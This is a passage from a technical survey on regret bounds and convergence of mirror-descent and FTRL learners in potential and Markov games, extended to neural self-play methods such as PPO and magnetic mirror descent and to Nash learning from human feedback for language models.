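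To get from a rising potential to an equilibrium, let g be the most that any player could gain by deviating in the current round. Let c be the smallest probability that any player ever puts on its best current actions. The last sum in the inequality is then at least cη²g²/3, so every update raises Φ by at least cηg²/3. Φ can't rise by more than φ in total. Adding up T rounds with η = 1/(φ√m) gives

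$$\text{Nash regret}\ \le\ \varphi\sqrt{\frac{3\sqrt m}{c\,T}}.$$

For 100 players, φ = 1 and c = 0.1, a Nash regret of 0.1 takes at most 30,000 rounds.

With many states, the same inequality holds at each state, weighted by how often the new joint policy visits it. Changing weights invalidated the regret argument for general Markov games, but here each state's contribution is zero or positive, so Φ cannot decrease whatever the weights are.

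### What the bound hides

The weights still affect the speed. A player who deviates may spend its time at states that the current policies rarely visit, where improvements add little to Φ. Alatur and colleagues' bound therefore contains a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often different policies visit each state and can be as large as the number of states S.

The number φ can also depend on m. In the congestion game with costs of load divided by m, the largest and smallest values of the potential differ by m/4 when the number of drivers is even. The bound is proportional to φ²√m, so in this game it grows like $m^{2.5}$.

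The constant c is the most serious problem. Alatur and colleagues rely on earlier work to show that c is positive, but that work assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated, and they note that c can be very small. In a one-state game with 100 players and ten actions, their entropy bound is better than their squared-distance bound only if c is above 1/2,400. Cen, Chen and Chi removed both c and the assumption in 2022 by adding an entropy bonus, but their result covers only one-state games, and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴.

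All these results also assume exact Q-values. Etesami's *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers bandit feedback in games where the potential property may fail by up to α. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, Nash regret falls like $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms. If they update after every step, it falls like $T^{-2/15}$. Halving the regret takes about 16 times as much data in the first case and 180 times as much in the second. The bounds contain no mismatch coefficient, but they include error terms that more data can't reduce, including one for how strongly a single player's action affects the transitions.

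### A spiral that takes exponentially long

How small can c get? Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, answer this indirectly, with a two-player game on which follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) is extremely slow. Both players receive the same payoff, which player 1's row and player 2's column determine. A small version of its core is

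$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0&0\\0&7&0&6\\0&8&9&0\\4&0&0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive entries form a spiral from 3 to 9. At each of these except the last, exactly one player can improve, gaining 1 by moving to the next entry.

That player has long been accumulating evidence against the better action. At 5, for example, player 1 gains by moving from row 4 to row 2. But while player 2 was using column 1, row 4 would have earned 4 per round and row 2 nothing. Row 2 now catches up by only 1 per round, so the wait is four times as long as all the rounds before it.

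Suppose the players have spent one round at 3, and the steps are so large that each player always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. They then spend about 3 rounds at 4 and about 16, 95, 666 and 5,327 rounds at the next four entries, reaching 9 after about 6,100 rounds. Mirror descent with squared distance doesn't carry old deficits forward, so it needs only about 2/η rounds for each switch.

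The full construction has A actions per player, with one extra row and column of large negative payoffs that send players from a uniform start to the beginning of the spiral. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that FTRL doesn't reach a 1/(8A)-Nash equilibrium for at least $2^{\Omega(A\log A)}$ rounds. Their bound contains the factor $((A-3)/e)^{A-3}$, which is 6 × 10¹⁴ for 21 actions. The bound holds for every regulariser that treats the actions alike and for steps $\eta_t=t^{-\alpha}$ with 0 ≤ α < 1, which includes η = 1 and 1/√t. It also applies to the entropy update with a constant step and a uniform start. A version with payoffs between −1 and 1 and polynomially more actions still takes exponential time.

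This doesn't contradict the upper bounds. The results for squared distance concern an update that forgets, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that mirror descent keeps its rate of order 1/ε² when the regulariser is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate. Squared distance is smooth, but negative entropy is not. The theorem of Fox and colleagues gives no rate, and that of Sun and colleagues applies only after an unknown number of updates, which may be exponential. The bound of Alatur and colleagues is divided by c. In the small spiral, the best action trails by about 5,300 at the last switch, so with η = 1 the entropy update would give it a probability of around $e^{-5300}$, and the bound would be true but too large to be useful.

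The potential keeps rising in the spiral if η is small enough, but very slowly. Small movements therefore do not show that FTRL is close to an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in zero-sum games.

The delay can be worse with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues also build an m-player game with two actions per player, in which always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far takes $2^{\Omega(2^m)}$ rounds to reach a Nash equilibrium. They leave open whether FTRL with small steps can be this slow.

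### Very many players

When m is very large, a single player hardly affects the crowd. Mean-field games, which two groups of mathematicians introduced independently around 2006, take the limit as m goes to infinity. Each player then faces only the distribution of the players' states and actions, and one policy can represent the whole population. The two-route calculation with identical drivers is a simple case. If each route's cost is its load divided by m, the limiting update multiplies the log-odds by 1 − η/2 when the probability is near ½, and the stability condition η < 4 no longer depends on m.

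### A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that the players do well, even if they share every reward. In the two-route game, drivers with identical policies and small step sizes end up choosing each route with probability ½ and earn ¼ on average, half of what they would earn on separate routes.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose two players have ten actions each. Both receive a reward of 1 if both choose action 1, 0.12 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Against a uniform opponent, action 1 has an expected reward of 0.1 and every other action has 0.108. From a uniform start, both players therefore move away from action 1, which lowers its expected reward further. They end up with a reward of 0.12. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to action 1 alone receives nothing, and Φ rises throughout. No choice of η helps,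 because the first update moves both players away from action 1 whatever the step size.

Some classes of games limit how costly a CCE can be. In congestion games whose costs grow linearly with the load, the total cost at any CCE is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that bounds of this kind carry over from Nash equilibria to everything that no-regret learners can reach, so the guarantee holds even if the players' strategies never converge.

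## How much of the theory carries over to neural-network learners?

Almost every guarantee so far assumes a learner that stores a separate probability for each action in each state. The board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, so no table can hold a policy for it. Practitioners instead train a neural network that maps a state to action probabilities. All states share the network's weights, so changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, and the closed-form entropy update no longer applies.

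### Turning the update into a loss

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, keep the objective of the exact update and let the network climb it by gradient steps. After collecting data with its current policy $\pi_k$, the network adjusts its weights θ to increase

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)-V^{\pi_k}(s)\big]-\frac1\eta\,D(\pi_\theta,\pi_k)\Big],$$

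where D is the KL divergence in state s. The difference Q − V is called the advantage. Subtracting V changes nothing in the exact update.

A single gradient step isn't enough, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the starting point $\pi_\theta=\pi_k$. The first step therefore ignores the divergence penalty and is an ordinary policy-gradient step. In tests on simulated robot-control tasks, Tomar and colleagues found that ten steps per batch of data worked best and that one step was clearly worse.

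The loss also weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. This is harmless for a tabular learner, which solves each state separately. A neural network shares parameters across states, so it fits common states at the expense of rare ones. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the use of the old policy's visits as a remaining gap between its implementation and its theory, which uses the current policy's visits.

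Tomar and colleagues set η = 1 − k/K in iteration k of K, so it falls from 1 to 0. They took the idea of shrinking steps from optimisation theory but did not use the formula for η from the regret bound. A shrinking step can make mirror descent fail when an opponent reverses the payoffs, but their tasks have no opponent. The 2025 paper on robust decision processes describes a different risk, that a policy can stop improving too early if its steps become too small.

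Averaged over five runs per task, the method's final score was higher than that of PPO (described next) on all six tasks. It also beat TRPO, which enforces a hard limit on the KL divergence, on five of the six. These results show that the mirror-descent loss trains networks well, but they are not evidence about regret or about settings with several learners.

### Clipping as a rougher substitute

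Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the KL charge with a cap. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{r\cdot\text{advantage},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\cdot\text{advantage}\big\}.$$

With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra.

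The clipping cap is the same however good the action is, whereas the KL penalty allows a larger step for a better action. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies tosses a fair coin and player 2 shows heads with probability 0.51. The entropy update with η = 0.1 moves player 1's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.5005. A learner that climbed the clipped objective until it stopped rising would move to 0.6, just as it would if player 2 always showed heads. PPO reduces this effect by taking only a few gradient steps per batch.

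The ratio can also exceed the cap because, as Tomar and colleagues point out, clipping removes an action's own gradient but other actions in the batch still change the shared weights.

In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues showed that PPO does surprisingly well in cooperative multi-agent games. They advised a clipping range of at most 0.2 and no more than about ten passes over each batch on hard tasks, arguing that larger policy changes make the environment less stable for the other agents. This matches the theory, in which learners change slowly enough for others to adapt, but the experiments measured scores, not policy drift or regret.

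### What the proofs assume

| In the proofs | In neural-network training |
|---|---|
| Exact Q-values, or enough samples to estimate them | A second network estimates values from sampled games |
| A separate policy in every state | All states share the same weights |
| A full solution of each update | A few gradient steps on a batch |
| η set from T, A and the range of payoffs | KL coefficient, clipping range, learning rate and gradient limits, mostly tuned |
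| Every player sees the state | Players often have hidden information |

The last row matters because the most remarkable practical successes have come in games such as poker, Stratego and Hanabi, as Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) observe in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*. In these games, the value of a move depends on what the opponent probably holds, and therefore on how both players would have played earlier, so the backward recursion over states that algorithms for Markov games rely on fails.

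Theorists had mostly avoided Q-values in imperfect-information games and used counterfactual values, which weight each situation by how likely the other players are to bring it about. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium of the game with a regulariser added. The guarantee covers the best policy so far, not necessarily the last one.

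### Seven thousand runs on games with hidden information

The theory's prediction about the entropy bonus can be tested on neural networks. Self-play should cycle without the bonus, but the current policies should settle near an equilibrium if the bonus is large enough. Magnetic mirror descent, the tabular method that combines the bonus with the KL penalty, also has a neural version, which adds the KL penalty to PPO's loss.

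Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that ordinary PPO also raises expected payoff, rewards entropy and limits the size of each update. They therefore proposed that well-tuned PPO should match the specialised game-theoretic methods.

One study compared seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games. One game is a version of Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million decision points, which is small enough to compute exploitability (half the duality gap) exactly.

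Three of the algorithms are general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and neural magnetic mirror descent. The other four come from game theory:

- NFSP trains each player against the average of its opponent's past policies.
- PSRO trains new policies against an equilibrium mixture of earlier ones.
- ESCHER is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).
- R-NaD is the regularisation method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program.

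For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky run in the first stage couldn't decide the result. They did 7,000 runs in total, each lasting 10 million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal, so replacing the KL penalty with clipping made little difference at this scale. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games, while PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind.

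The entropy coefficient made a large difference. Average exploitability was lowest for coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01, which suit single-agent problems. Earlier papers may have found PPO weak in such games because researchers ran it with almost none of the entropy term that stops the cycling.

The comparison may favor the policy-gradient methods. The random search multiplied or divided most default settings by up to eight, and the default entropy coefficient for these methods, 0.05, came from earlier work on this kind of game, so their search started in the right region. Several defaults for the rival methods came from examples on a much smaller poker game, and good settings may lie outside the range tried. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that four of the five games are alike. The evidence that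 the entropy coefficient matters is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the algorithms, because it compares each method with itself.

### Do the theory's step sizes apply?

The same experiments used a step size far larger than the values from the theory. The default KL coefficient, 1/η, was 0.05, which corresponds to η = 20. With the default settings, a run of 10 million steps contains about 9,800 updates. For that many updates, nine actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret formula gives η ≈ 0.021, or a coefficient of about 47. The convergence condition for magnetic mirror descent in matrix games, η ≤ τ/L², requires a coefficient of at least 20 when τ = 0.05 and the largest payoff L is 1.

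The nominal η is only one of several limits on how far the policy moves in each update, and often not the binding one, so the networks did not necessarily move a thousand times too fast. Each update consisted of 16 gradient steps with a small learning rate and a clipped objective, so the network stopped long before it reached the maximum of its objective. PPO also divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, which rescales both η and τ by an amount that varies from batch to batch.

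The networks also did not get close to equilibrium. As a check on their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained neural magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps and measured an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games and 0.20 in one of the Hex games. A tabular version of CFR reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in those games after 512 iterations. The bias of a constant entropy bonus and the network's approximation error may each explain part of the gap, but the experiments don't separate them.

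Li and colleagues note that researchers usually choose these settings from domain knowledge, and propose a controller that adjusts them automatically. The controller tries pairs of candidate settings and decides the direction of the next change based only on which one did better, not by how much. It matched or beat the baselines on 15 small games, but it has to measure the distance to equilibrium during training, which is impractical in large games.

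### Stratego

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, applied the same ideas to full Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost less than $8,000. They estimate that training DeepNash, which did not reach the level of top humans, cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

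The network that chooses moves trains on PPO's clipped objective with ε = 0.2, plus two KL penalties. The first penalizes distance from the policy that collected the data, with a constant coefficient of 0.1. The second, with coefficient $0.05/n^{0.3}$ in training iteration n, penalizes distance from a fixed "magnet" policy, which picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it.

The learning rate stays at 10⁻⁴ for about 2,300 iterations, then shrinks like $n^{-1.1}$ until it reaches 5 × 10⁻⁶ at around iteration 35,000 of 42,000. The step size and the regularisation strength therefore both decrease during training. This loosely follows the condition η ≤ τ/L², but the theorem assumes a fixed τ and doesn't supply the exponents 0.3 and 1.1. Weakening the magnet too fast collapsed the policy's randomness and often made the policy easy to exploit, while weakening it too slowly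 left the program weak.

The KL coefficient is again a poor guide to the size of the steps. For Barrage, a faster variant of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the team used a coefficient of 0.001, a hundred times smaller, with a constant learning rate, and that program also beat top human players.

During play, Ataraxos does carry out the exact update. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out every candidate move, and averages the results into an estimated value q(a), on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. It then takes one step of magnetic mirror descent from the network's policy π towards

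$$x(a)\ \propto\ \Big(e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\Big)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where ρ is the magnet, α = 0.002 is its weight and β = 1/η is the charge for moving. This is a table with one row, so the update needs no gradient steps. The table below shows what happened when the researchers changed β. Its third column assumes two moves that the network and the magnet each rate equally, with one estimated to be 0.05 better.

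| Charge β | Step size η | Odds in favour of the better move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 1 | 2095 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.6 | 2160 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 9.7 | 2218 |
| 0 | unlimited | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1733 |

The confidence intervals of the two middle rows overlap, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The last row clearly shows that without the penalty for changing the policy, search made the program much worse than no search at all, because it exploited quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share. Of the neural-network results here, this is the most direct test of the trade-off in choosing η. However, it tests a single update, not regret over many rounds, and the value of 50 came from tuning.

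The team's methods also set a record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. The convergence theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, so these results aren't evidence for it.

### Averaging the weights

The guarantee for average play doesn't extend to averaged network weights, but a running average of recent weights works well in practice. In Ataraxos, the averaged network played at least as well as the current network, and its performance varied less across three training runs.

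Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the current weights in a real-time strategy game. Their agent, trained with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Averaging may help because nearby weights are similar enough for their average to smooth out noise and small cycles. The benefit of averaging resembles what the theory of average play predicts, but the experiment doesn't test that theory.

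*EMAgnet* (2026) uses the running average as the magnet, a neural version of the moving magnet that earlier work tried in the tabular setting. A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every action, including bad ones, whereas the average follows the policy as it improves. In most of the games tested, EMAgnet's policies were less exploitable than those of PPO with a uniform magnet. In several games, the average was significantly less exploitable than the final policy over 24 seeds.

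*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* connects proof and practice more closely. It gives a convergence guarantee, checks it numerically, and reports results for networks trained on five board games without hidden information, including 9×9 Go and Othello. Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus both matter.

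### Language models that play against themselves

Developers often train a language model on human preferences by first fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, each answer has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. No scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each 70% of the time.

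Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use the scores. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the developer first fits a model of the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game based on that model. Two players each answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The payoffs sum to 1, as in matching pennies. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides, and at equilibrium no other policy beats it more than half the time.

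Developers also charge the model for KL distance from a reference model, with weight τ, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has a unique equilibrium, the quantal response equilibrium. For answers y to a given prompt, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the exact mirror-descent update as

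$$\pi^{\text{new}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\pi(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi)},$$

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that people prefer y to an answer drawn from π. This is the entropy-bonus update with the reference model as its magnet. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same form for conversations with several turns, with Q-values in place of the preference probabilities.

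With one answer per prompt, each prompt is a matrix game, so changing state visits are no longer a problem. The difficulty is the number of actions, A. For 500-word answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, ln A is about 5,400, and the standard bound would need more than a million rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.05. However, the bound depends on the distance from the starting policy. A learner that starts at the reference model, with η = 0.2, needs only about 2,000 rounds for the same guarantee against policies within a KL divergence of 10 from that model.

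*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the current policies converge if the step size is chosen carefully. It also proves that convergence is still fast with an infinite η, which removes the penalty for moving away from the current policy, when preferences are close enough to a sum of separate scores. If they are exactly such a sum, the opponent's policy doesn't affect which answers are better, so a single update reaches the equilibrium. The reference penalty stabilises the updates here. In the Stratego search, where the magnet's weight was only 0.002, removing the penalty for moving was disastrous.

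These theorems concern the exact update. A language model can only approximate it, by gradient steps on sampled answers, and its optimiser has a learning rate that does not appear in the theorems. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* also assumes that the model can represent the equilibrium policy exactly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the method to image generators and keeps the KL penalty because it makes training more stable than moving straight to the best response. That reason resembles the theory, but stable training does not test the theory's bounds.

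One method avoids the gap between the theory and neural-network learners by not updating the network. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws N answers from the reference model, uses a preference model to compare them in pairs, and runs mirror descent in closed form on the resulting N × N game. With 64 answers, that takes about 2,000 comparisons. The proof bounds the duality gap through cumulative regret, as for any zero-sum matrix game, and a separate term accounts for what the small game leaves out or gets wrong.
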